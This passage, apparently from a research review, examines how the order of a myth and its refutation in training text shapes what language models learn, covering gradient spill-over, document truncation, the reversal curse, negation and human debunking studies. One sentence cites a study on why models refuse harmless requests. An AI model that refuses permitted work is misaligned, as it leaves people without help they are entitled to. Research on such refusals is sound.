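| Training step | Correct completions | Classifier score | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
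| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

This match is much looser than in the small models. Memorisation and separation increased together from step 3,000 on, but the extra uncertainty kept growing after memorisation had slowed. Normalisation also didn't seem to create the separation in Pythia, where the separation built up gradually over many layers. Large models probably develop a truth direction differently from the toy model, which shows only one way it can arise.

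Language models may not have a single truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the type of task, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. A direction that marks the brain myth as false when a model judges the sentence may therefore have little effect when the model answers a question.

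### When a true statement follows a false one

A refutation breaks the pattern in Ravfogel and colleagues' data, because it follows a false statement with a true one. In the 200 texts above, if every myth page endorsed the myth and every other page stayed true, knowing whether the first statement was true would lower the loss by 0.69 when predicting whether the next one is true. With 70 refutations among the 100 myth pages, the gain is only 0.12. Recognising the myth also helps predict whether a refutation follows, and the 0.34 reduction in loss there makes up part of the difference. Refutations therefore weaken the incentive that Ravfogel and colleagues studied and partly replace it with an incentive to track which claims people dispute.

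Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence from real text fits this second incentive better than the first. They used articles that Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) labelled for *MAVEN-FACT*. About 2.1 percent of the events they counted were "certain-false", and two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But Li and colleagues had told their annotators to judge from the text alone, so a "certain-false" event is one that, according to the article, did not happen. The count therefore shows that denials cluster, which a model needs to recognise a debunking page, but it doesn't measure whether false assertions cluster.

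A worse problem is that the "true" attribute of a subject in the toy data is the one that appears with it most often, while the false ones are random. A popular myth, however, is the same every time. If "10 percent" usually follows "People use only", the toy mechanism would classify the myth as true and a page that gives the real figure as unreliable.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the effects of random and repeated errors. He trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the training frequencies would give it 50 percent. In a model with 86 million parameters, the share was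 59.0 percent when the errors were random. It was 48.8 percent when the errors all followed one consistent false rule, so the correct solution had no advantage. Another kind of false rule left the correct solution slightly ahead, for reasons that remain unclear.

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the model's preference depended mostly on how often they appeared. At 60 percent of the texts, the model preferred them in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it preferred them in 90 percent. None of the solutions in Krestnikov's texts were marked as wrong, so the results don't show how much a refutation would help. They do suggest that without one, a model has little protection against an error that people repeat consistently.

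A model that can identify a claim as false may still not have learned what is true. In the toy model, a false statement makes the next prediction less confident but does not supply a better answer. Llama could recover the correct language after false statements because it had already learned it. A refutation that contains only "This is a myth" does not give the model a correct answer to learn.

### A myth the model seldom meets

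If every claim had to go through both phases separately, a rare myth would never reach the second. In the 512-subject experiment, each subject had appeared about 500 times by the end of the first phase and about 3,750 times before the truth direction emerged. A rumour on a few dozen pages would fall far short of either number. Large models can memorise from far fewer repetitions than that toy model, but they could still learn to complete the rumour before they represented it as false.

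However, once the toy model has this mechanism, it can make the same comparison for any subject whose correct attribute it has memorised. A model that has learned from neuroscience textbooks that people use all of their brains could spot the claim that they use only 10 percent as false the first time it appeared. But the model may have nothing to compare with a new rumour about a local fire. If it memorised the rumour first, the toy mechanism would treat the rumour as true until the real account became more frequent. These examples go beyond what Ravfogel and colleagues tested, since they trained the models in their language experiments on one type of fact at a time and left generalisation between types to later work.

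The second phase may not be permanent. Wen and colleagues found swings between general and shallow habits after trillions of tokens of training, and they suspect that the most recent data determines which the model shows. Two saved versions of the same model might therefore answer differently about a rare myth.

A direct question may also fail to reveal a rare myth. A myth that appears on only a few pages usually appears in just one or two wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies they had seen in a single wording but couldn't answer questions about them. A tester who asked about the fire might therefore find no trace of the rumour, even though the model would complete it for a user who happened to type its opening words.

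## How does the order of myth and fact change the gradient?

Training a model on a myth makes the myth more probable after the words that preceded it and, to some extent, after other words. The order of a refutation determines which words precede the myth. In a model simple enough to work out by hand, training on a fact-first page can shift the prediction after a neutral opening towards the myth by only one-fifteenth as much as training on a myth-first page. The size of this advantage depends on how predictable the warning makes the myth and on how closely the model's hidden state after the warning resembles its state after the neutral opening.

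### One training step on the output layer

Suppose that training changes only the output layer, which turns hidden states into logits, and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Let $h$ be the hidden state after some words on a training page. The output layer holds a list of weights $w_k$ for each token $k$, and the token's logit is the dot product

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

which multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If the token that comes next on the page is $t$, and the model gave it probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is $p - 1$. By the chain rule, the gradient on its weights is $(p-1)h$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves against the gradient:

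$$w_t \leftarrow w_t + \eta\,(1-p)\,h$$

Now take a different context, where the hidden state is $h'$. The same weights produce the logit there, so it changes as well:

$$\Delta z'_t = \eta\,(1-p)\;h\cdot h'$$

The step changes the target token's logit in the second context by $\eta\,(1-p)\,h\cdot h'$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is the token's probability on the training page, and $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states on the training page and in the second context. The logit of every other token $k$ changes by $-\eta\,p_k\,h\cdot h'$, where $p_k$ is its probability on the training page. If $h\cdot h'$ is zero, the step has no effect in the second context.

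The formula is a special case of a result that Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived for whole networks. They write the change in the log-probabilities of all tokens in the second context as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's predicted probabilities on the training page minus the one-hot vector for the actual next token, so its entry for that token is $-(1-p)$. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the logits in the two contexts respond to changes in the weights. If only the output layer trains, $\mathcal{K}$ reduces to $h\cdot h'$ times the identity matrix. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The subtraction is necessary because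 raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

For text, Ren and Sutherland sum one such term for each token of the training page. Because of the causal mask, each term depends only on the words up to that token.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 makes the answer "4" more probable for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes its probability for images of a 0. They also finetuned small language models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. As training went on, the preferred answer to one question became more probable after a different question. They suggest this is how finetuning can lead a model to answer one question with phrases or facts from another. In the same way, a model that learned a myth after a warning could repeat it in response to a prompt that looks unrelated.

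### Applying the formula to the three wordings

The second context is the opening "People use only", with no warning before it. We scale the hidden states so that each has an overlap of 1 with itself, and measure the push on "10 percent" in step sizes.

| Wording | Words before "10 percent" | Probability of "10 percent" there | Overlap with the bare opening | Push at the bare opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
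| Myth-first | "People use only" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fact-first, uninformative warning | The true account, then "A common myth says that people use only" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Fact-first, informative warning | The same | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Negation inside the sentence | "People do not use only" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The overlap of 1 follows from the myth-first page beginning with the bare opening. The other overlaps and all the probabilities are assumed for illustration.

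Putting the fact first weakens the push in two ways. The warning changes the hidden state, which cuts the push from 0.9 to 0.27. If the words "a common myth says" also raise the probability the model assigns to the 10 percent claim, the prediction error on the number shrinks, and the push falls to 0.06.

A negation inside the sentence also comes before the claim, so a model could learn to produce "10 percent" after "People do not use only" without becoming more likely to produce it after "People use only". But "do not" is a small change to the text, and under the table's assumptions it changes the hidden state only slightly. In that case, training on the negated sentence pushes the model toward "10 percent" after "People use only" nearly as strongly as myth-first text does, even though the sentence is true. A word placed before the myth reduces this effect only to the extent that the model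 represents the two contexts differently.

Repeated training makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that the model trains on a page until it gives "10 percent" a probability of 0.9 in the page's own context, and that all other answers count as one alternative, which keeps the arithmetic exact. The log-odds of "10 percent" at the bare opening then rise by the overlap times their rise on the page. If the probability of "10 percent" at the bare opening starts at 0.1, myth-first training raises it to 0.9, while fact-first training raises it to 0.29 with the uninformative warning and to 0.12 with the informative one.

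A direct question such as "How much of their brains do people use?" is a different context from all of these, and its overlap with the myth-first page may be well below 1. The page's format could matter as much as its wording. When Ren and Sutherland finetuned a model on one answer and tracked others, answers written by ChatGPT strongly affected one another whatever their meaning. Rephrasings that kept an answer's format usually stayed more probable than those that kept its meaning. By analogy, training on a debunking page in question-and-answer form might raise the probability of both the myth and the correction in response to a user's question more than training on an essay would.

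### Which claim the model learns on its own

The formula also applies to the correction. On a fact-first page, the true account follows a neutral opening, and the myth follows the true account. On a myth-first page, the order is reversed. The order therefore determines which claim the model learns to predict after a neutral opening and which it learns to predict mainly after the other claim.

The two claims can also compete directly. Suppose both pages use the phrase "the share of the brain that people use is", followed by "10 percent" or "100 percent". The myth-first page gives "10 percent" at the neutral opening and "100 percent" later, after calling the first figure a myth. The fact-first page gives "100 percent" at the opening and "10 percent" later. Each answer starts with a probability of 0.1 in both contexts, unless a row lists a different value for the later one. The table adds up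 the pushes from both answers, with an overlap of 0.3 between the two contexts.

| Page | Push on "10 percent" at the neutral opening | Push on "100 percent" at the neutral opening |
|---|---|---|
| Myth-first | +0.87 | +0.17 |
| Fact-first, uninformative warning | +0.17 | +0.87 |
| Fact-first, "10 percent" at 0.8 after the warning | −0.04 | +0.87 |

In the last row, training on a page that contains the myth makes the myth slightly less probable at the neutral opening. Training on "100 percent" pushes "10 percent" down by 0.1, and the later mention of the myth pushes it back up by only 0.06. With these numbers, the net effect is negative whenever the warning raises the probability of "10 percent" above two thirds.

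This depends on the correction filling the same slot as the myth. "Scans show activity throughout the brain" does not compete with "10 percent" in this way, since a model would already assign "10 percent" little probability after "Scans show". In the simplified model, a fact-checker who wants the correction to displace the myth should make it answer the same question in the same form.

### Famous myths and new rumours

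A warning that a myth is coming helps a model predict the myth only if the model has already trained on it. After "A common myth says that people use only", a model trained on a century's worth of text about the brain can predict "10 percent". But if a model has never processed a rumour, it can't predict the name that follows "A false rumour says that the fire was started by". If it gives the rumoured name a probability of 0.001, the push at a neutral opening is 0.3 step sizes for fact-first text, five times the 0.06 for the famous myth. Myth-first text would give a push of almost 1. Putting the fact first still reduces the push, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 15.

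Repeated training widens the gap between its relative effects on old and new myths. Suppose that the rumour also has a probability of 0.001 at the neutral opening, and that training raises it to 0.9 after the warning. With an overlap of 0.3, its probability at the neutral opening increases about fifteenfold, to 1.5 percent, while the famous myth's rose from 10 to 12 percent. The rumour is still less likely than the famous myth, but fact-first training has increased its probability by a much larger factor.

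Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found this kind of dependence in real models. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords. They then trained other models on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive small batches of other data. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers measured this spill-over as the ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme.

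Of the eight properties tested, the keyword's probability in its own text before training correlated most robustly with the spill-over. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spilled over, while those above it did so very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In a test that spaced the text out among other training data, the pattern appeared after just three presentations. The spill-over was much weaker on prompts about a different theme, such as jobs or countries, as one would expect if it depends on similarity between contexts.

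The single-step formula doesn't explain the threshold. The factor $1-p$ is 0.99999 for a keyword with probability 0.00001 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001, so both get practically the same push. The repeated-training version does somewhat better, because the rarer keyword's probability has further to rise, but it predicts a gradual decline instead of a threshold. It also predicts that spill-over will grow in step with memorisation. Sun and colleagues found that, over the first five training steps, the two grew together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

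Their intervention is closer to what a writer can control. For the 48 texts with the most spill-over, they had the surprising claim rewritten with intermediate steps, so that less of the surprise fell on the keyword. This reduced spill-over by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text. Because these texts were the worst cases, the typical benefit may be smaller. The rewriting reduced spill-over more than ordinary paraphrasing did, which suggests that the keyword's predictability mattered, not just the variety of wording.

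An informative warning before a myth can also make the myth's words easier for the model to predict. Before quoting a new rumour, for example, a writer could describe who spread it, what kind of person it blames, and why people found it plausible. However, this description would itself be new text about the rumour. Also, none of the rewritten texts in the experiment were refutations.

### When a cut separates the myth from its refutation

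In pretraining, the model often has only part of a page in its context, not the whole page as assumed so far. Models train on windows of a fixed length. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang et al., 2024) describes the common way of filling these windows, which is to join all the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result every few thousand tokens. A prediction in one window cannot use anything in the window before it.

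A cut affects the two orders differently:

| Order | What a cut between myth and refutation removes | Push on the myth at the bare opening |
|---|---|---|
| Myth-first | The refutation's influence on how the model processes the myth (the later-loss gradient), and the claim that "This is a myth" refers to | Stays at 0.9 |
| Fact-first | The true account and the warning before the myth | Can rise from 0.06 to as much as 0.9 |

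Each cut does more harm to fact-first text, because it turns it into myth-first text with no refutation. The myth-first page was already training the model to produce "10 percent" without a warning, so the cut doesn't strengthen that training, though it removes any benefit the later correction would have brought.

A cut is more likely to separate the warning from the myth when they are farther apart. With a cut every 2,048 tokens, the chance is the number of tokens between them divided by 2,048. The phrase "A common myth says that people use only" puts roughly eight tokens between the start of the warning and the number, so the chance is about 0.4 percent and the average push stays at 0.06. If the only warning is a headline 300 tokens earlier, the chance is about 15 percent, and the average push could triple to 0.18. Windows of 8,192 tokens would lower that chance to less than 4 percent.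 A fact-first writer can nearly eliminate the problem by putting the warning in the same sentence as the myth, but if a myth-first writer delays the correction by three paragraphs, the chance of a cut between them is 15 percent.

Ding and colleagues use a small mathematical example to show why losing the start of a text matters. The first token of a sequence is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token matches it with probability $p$. A model trained on sequences without their first token predicts complete sequences worse than a model trained on whole sequences, even with unlimited data. The difference shrinks as more tokens become visible, and it shrinks faster when $p$ is high, because the later tokens then reveal the first. A debunking page is similar if the first token stands for the warning. When the page keeps repeating that the claim is false, a model can soon infer from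 the later text that the page is a debunking, even without the headline.

Most of this cutting is avoidable. Ding and colleagues split only documents longer than a window, then pack the pieces into windows with as little empty space as possible. On their data, this needed at most about 0.003 percent more windows than the ordinary method. Most documents in their web text were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they stayed whole.

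They then trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens with each method. The largest gains for ordinary language came on tasks where the model must follow context that conflicts with what it has memorised. With 2,048-token windows, accuracy rose from 45.6 to 51.0 percent on questions with altered source passages, and from 35.6 to 41.6 percent on a test where the instruction conflicts with a well-known phrase. A model needs much the same ability to let "a common myth says" change its next prediction, so cutting documents may also make it respond less to warnings on pages that remain intact.

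Factual knowledge changed less. Accuracy on a trivia test without source passages rose from 57.0 to 57.2 percent. On science questions, it rose 2.7 points for a harder set but did not rise for an easier one. Ding and colleagues think that models still learn common facts because other documents repeat them, while rarer facts are more easily lost. The same reasoning suggests that cuts matter little for the brain myth and more for a local rumour that only a few pages refute.

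Even when documents are packed whole, a window may contain several unrelated ones, and unless the training program blocks it, a prediction in one can use the text of an earlier one. A myth-first page might then follow a recipe or a football report, so the model's hidden state at "People use only" would differ slightly from what it would be with nothing before the page. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) tests how packing affects a model's ability to combine facts, varying the number of documents per window and whether attention can cross between them. It notes that much about the effects of packing on language models is still not understood.

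### Where the simple model fails

The simplified model freezes everything that computes $h$, so it has no later-loss gradient. The table of pushes therefore leaves out the main way a later refutation could help.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits the similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ into two parts. The representation component is the dot product of the hidden states times the identity matrix, as in the simplified model. The gradient component, which the simplified model omits, covers the rest of the network. Because of the identity matrix, the representation component passes a push on "10 percent" only to "10 percent", whereas the gradient component can pass a push on one token to the logit of another. Depending on what the network has learned, the gradient component could add to the push towards the myth, cancel it or reverse it.

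Measuring the full term would replace the assumed overlaps with real ones, but it takes a lot of computation. Each pair of tokens requires multiplying two matrices, each with one row for every vocabulary entry and one column for every weight in the network. Ren and Sutherland therefore computed only a lower bound on the term's size for language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, but it only approximates the term, and only for the first token of each response.

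A calculation for one training step may not stay accurate over many steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points out that the formula keeps only first-order terms, and that the omitted terms can matter over a long run of training. The formula also leaves out momentum, which common training methods use to carry part of each update into later ones. Ren does not assume that overlaps stay fixed, only that the ranking of which contexts affect one another most stays fairly stable. In the digit experiment, it did so after an unsettled start. A stable ranking would be enough to show that fact-first text spills over less than myth-first text, but not that the difference is a factor of fifteen.

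Even with perfect measurements, the overlap would probably not be zero. Hidden states in any two English sentences about the brain are likely to have features in common, such as the language, the topic and the kind of word due next. Write the two states as $h = c + u$ and $h' = c + u'$, where $c$ is the part they share and the remainders $u$ and $u'$ are at right angles to it and to each other. Then

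$$h \cdot h' = c \cdot c$$

If the shared features make up 30 percent of each state's squared length, the overlap is 0.3, even if the rest of each state clearly distinguishes an opening with a warning from one without. Training on the myth after a warning therefore also makes the myth somewhat more likely when there is no warning.

Sun and colleagues found that a real network can memorise new texts with less spill-over than this. When they discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight changes from training, PaLM 2 still retained the new texts, but the spill-over fell by a median of 96 percent. In the simplified model, where hidden states are fixed, the overlap would make spill-over rise and fall with memorisation.

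Other training text can also undo the leak. Given enough text in which something other than the myth follows the neutral opening, a model that can tell the contexts apart will eventually match the frequencies in each. The order in which some pages presented the myth will then no longer affect its predictions after the neutral opening. The overlap has a lasting effect where such text is scarce, as with a new rumour that people have so far mentioned only to deny.

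## What do experiments on order show?

Language models answer questions best about whatever a training text states first, which would be the myth on a myth-first page and the correction on a fact-first page. But the experiments behind this finding used true or invented facts, not refutations, so applying it to refutations is an inference. The studies below that varied the order of real refutations tested people and found that order made little difference.

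### Moving one sentence down the page

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, tested whether a fact's position in a training document affects how well a model answers questions about it. They finetuned Llama-2 Chat, an open model from Meta, on two sets of documents. One set describes 3,000 invented people, with nine facts about each in a fixed order from birthday to hobby. The other contains summaries from 2,385 Wikipedia articles about 2023 films. The film material was almost entirely new to the model, which could answer only about 1 percent of questions about such articles before training. The training data also included questions and answers about some of the people and films, and the test questions were about others.

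In the main experiment, the researchers moved one sentence to second place, third place and so on in every document, and trained a separate model on each version. They moved the sentence about the person's birthday in the biographies and the opening sentence in the film documents. The sentence and the question about it stayed the same. On both sets, accuracy fell substantially when the sentence was in the middle or near the end. Versions of the model with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better at every position but showed the same decline.

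The models had memorised the later sentences, since they predicted the film articles almost perfectly when given the preceding text. But when the researchers tested the moved sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training, the later it had appeared, the worse the models predicted it. Saito and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes each sentence depend on the text before it. If a document always runs A, B, C, the model learns to produce C after those exact versions of A and B, but a question words A and B differently. Doubling the training improved answers about the first sentence but did little for the rest.

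Replacing one input token in five with a random one during training reduced this dependence. The model still had to predict the correct next token, but it could not rely on the exact form of the earlier words because they kept changing. In the 70-billion-parameter model, moving the sentence then lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for film articles in their original order, by the position of the sentence that contains the answer.

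| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| The same, with noise | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| The same, with noise | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

Some of the drop after the first sentence probably comes from the content, because film articles tend to open with simple facts, such as who made the film. Content matters less in the invented biographies, where every fact fits a short template. The smallest model's accuracy on these fell unevenly from 98.4 percent for the birthday to 78.7 percent for the hobby. Noise raised hobby accuracy to 96.2 percent.

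If the same pattern holds for refutations, a model that trains on a myth-first page learns to predict "10 percent" from very little preceding text, and learns to predict the correction after the myth. A direct question should then bring up the myth more easily than the correction. A fact-first page should have the opposite effect. This agrees with the single-step calculation, in which a warning before the myth reduced how much training raised the probability of "10 percent" after a neutral opening.

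It also suggests a drawback to using noise as a remedy. Noise makes later sentences easier to retrieve whatever they contain, so it would help the correction on a myth-first page but help the myth on a fact-first page. At the rate Saito and colleagues used, it would also replace the word "myth" in the warning one time in five. They also tried shuffling the sentences, which raised average accuracy on the film articles from 14.9 to 24.4 percent. On a debunking page, however, shuffling would often put the myth ahead of its warning.

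The effect may be weaker on real debunking pages. The later sentences in these documents added facts about the same person or film, whereas the later sentences in a refutation contradict what came before, and a model might process a contradiction differently. Each film also had only one article, which the model trained on about 100 times. This is more like a new rumour with a single fact-check than like the 10 percent myth, which appears in many contexts in training data.

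### Which words come before which

Another way to study order is to start from a model's answer and look for the training texts that made it more likely. The direct method would be to add one text to the training data, retrain the model and compare, but nobody could afford to do this for thousands of texts. Influence functions estimate the result from the gradients of a model that has already been trained. The influence of a training text $z$ on a quantity $f$ is

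$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the text, and $f$ is the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt. The Hessian matrix $\mathbf{H}$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse shrinks any change that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Without $\mathbf{H}$, the formula would reduce to a dot product of two gradients, much like the calculation for a single training step. A positive result means adding the text would make the completion more probable.

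Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated this calculation for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for the texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The wording of the top texts varied a good deal, but the phrase about the first president consistently came before the name.

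The researchers then tested the pattern with invented facts, such as the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Rewording a training sentence preserved its influence on the completion as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the description from this reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its connection to the office.

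Translation showed the same effect. When a prompt asked the 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. One of these texts had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the two languages reduced this to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. That is about a fourfold drop, whereas Grosse and colleagues report that swapping cut the influence at least tenfold across the top texts.

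They suggest that the cause is how a transformer divides its work. The lower layers process words the model has already received, while the upper layers predict the next word. A text that begins with "George Washington" trains the lower layers to process the name, but it does not directly train the upper layers to produce it.

This result says less about fact-first text than it might seem to. In all three wordings of the brain myth, "people use" or "people do not use" comes before "10 percent", so any of them could influence the answer to a question about how much of the brain people use. Changing the meaning of a training sentence also reduced its influence, so a "not" or a "common myth says" may weaken the effect, but Grosse and colleagues did not measure refutations. What their finding does suggest is that the two orders teach different skills:

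| Question | Answer | Order that should teach it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that people use only 10 percent of their brains?" | "No, that is a myth." | Myth-first, where the claim precedes the label |
| "What is a common myth about the brain?" | "That people use only 10 percent of it." | Fact-first, where the label precedes the claim |
| "How much of their brains do people use?" | "10 percent." | Either |

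The pattern also suggests that fact-checkers could try putting the number before the topic, as in "The 10 percent figure for brain use is false." If the pattern holds, training on that sentence should do little to make a model answer "10 percent" when someone asks about the brain.

The formula uses the gradient of the loss on the whole training text, which includes the later-loss gradient that flows back from later words to earlier ones. In the reversed Astrobia sentence, the losses on the description therefore adjusted how the model processed the name, but this had essentially no effect on its ability to produce the name from the description. If the same is true of refutations, adding "This is a myth" after the claim may do little to change what the model produces before it.

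Influence functions describe small changes around a model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues note that a full training run might overcome the effect of word order in ways the method cannot detect. They also left out the weights of the attention layers, which any signal from a later word has to pass through.

However, finetuning experiments have produced a matching result in models' behaviour. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the effect, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted a model with the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

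Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare however much text a model trains on. To address this, they train on every text twice, once forward and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. If a page states a myth and then says "This is a myth", the reversed copy would put that label before the claim, while the forward copy would still start with the claim.

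The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80 percent accuracy on one reversed task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0 percent.

### When the correction comes later in training

A myth may also appear in one document and its correction in another, thousands of training steps later. Tian and Rizoiu studied this by training models on false statements about countries' capitals. They first tried 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries, but the false answers did not fade. In a Qwen model, the number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the matching true statements did suppress the false answers.

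The experiment suggests that a correction can override a myth in a model's direct answers when the correction comes later and answers the same question. It did not test refutations, because the true statements were separate texts that did not mention the false ones.

### Does the word "not" change the prediction?

In the sentence "People do not use only 10 percent of their brains," the effect of "do not" on the model's prediction of the number depends on how well the model handles negation. Two studies tested this by prompting already trained models, with no further training.

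For *Say What You Mean!* (2023), Chen, Shi and colleagues collected 4,000 everyday claims, half of them false, such as "lions live in the ocean." They asked models yes-or-no questions about each claim. In a separate test, they gave the models keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean" and asked for a true sentence. With ten examples in the prompt, one version of OpenAI's InstructGPT answered 84.7 percent of the questions about false claims correctly, but included the necessary negation in only 61.4 percent of its sentences about them. For the largest version of Google's Flan-T5, the figures were 80.8 and 28.2 percent. The models often wrote sentences such as "Lions live in the ocean" even though they had correctly denied the same claim in the yes-or-no test.

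Keywords did not explain the gap, because the models did almost as well on the yes-or-no test when it used keywords too. The gap resembles the feared effect of training on refutations, in which a model can deny a claim someone else has raised but may state the claim when nobody has. But when the researchers asked a full question and requested a sentence in reply, the sentences were nearly as accurate as the yes-or-no answers.

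Chen and colleagues trace the problem partly to how often words occur together. The three best models they examined for this effect did worst on false facts whose words appear together most often in ordinary text. For example, "worms" and "birds" often appear in the same sentence, so models tended to write that worms can eat birds. A refutation also puts the myth's words together, so it could strengthen this association even though it denies the claim.

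Refutations could help with the other cause given in the study, which is that people seldom write down what is not the case, so models have few negated sentences to learn from. Adding more negated examples to the prompt improved the sentences about false facts, and debunking pages supply this kind of text. The models in the study date from 2020 to 2022, and the newest, ChatGPT, already included the negation 78.4 percent of the time.

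In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside six open models. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts, but in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer in at least 95 percent of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer the model preferred.

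The researchers traced these failures to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with a term even when the term was negated. When they switched off that attention, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Across saved versions of another model, OLMo2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

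Zhou and colleagues found two processes in the middle layers that handle negation correctly. Mostly, the model builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". To a lesser extent, it suppresses words related to the negated term. They found signs of the first process in more than 80 percent of their examples and signs of suppression in more than 30 percent.

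The table of pushes for the three wordings uses an assumed overlap of 0.9 between the hidden states after "People use only" and "People do not use only". In Llama-3.1, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly, from the fourth layer on, whether a phrase was negated. The model therefore represents the two contexts differently, though they could still overlap heavily because of the features they share. The shortcut in the later layers is also a reason to expect some of the training on "do not use only 10 percent" to carry over to the sentence without "not".

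### What human readers take from each order

The advice to lead with the fact comes from research on people. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a writer state the fact, warn that a myth is coming, mention the myth once, explain why it misleads and then repeat the fact. The handbook's 22 authors produced it through a consensus process. It advises opening with the fact only if the fact is simple and memorable. When the truth is too complicated to state briefly, the writer may do better to start by explaining why the myth is wrong.

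Lewandowsky and colleagues once worried that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. By 2020, they judged this risk small. Repetition does make unchallenged claims seem truer, but thorough attempts to produce the same effect with corrections had failed. The group also reports that mentioning the myth once helps people update their beliefs.

Researchers had done little controlled testing of the order itself before Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues ran four experiments with real refutations for *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021).

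| Participants | What they received | Which order worked better |
|---|---|---|
| 588 US adults | An article with false claims about climate change, then a correction | Fact-first, on one of three measures |
| 1,002 students of an online course | Four video lectures about climate myths | Neither |
| 99 online workers | Short corrections on five topics, with a test straight afterward | Neither |
| 197 university students | The same short corrections, with a test one or three weeks later | Myth-first, slightly |

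Correcting the myths mattered much more than the order. In the online course, scores rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5 whether the myth or the correction came first. In the experiment with university students, the largest difference between formats had a partial eta squared of 0.02, compared with 0.28 when the analysis included uncorrected claims. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains once other factors are accounted for.

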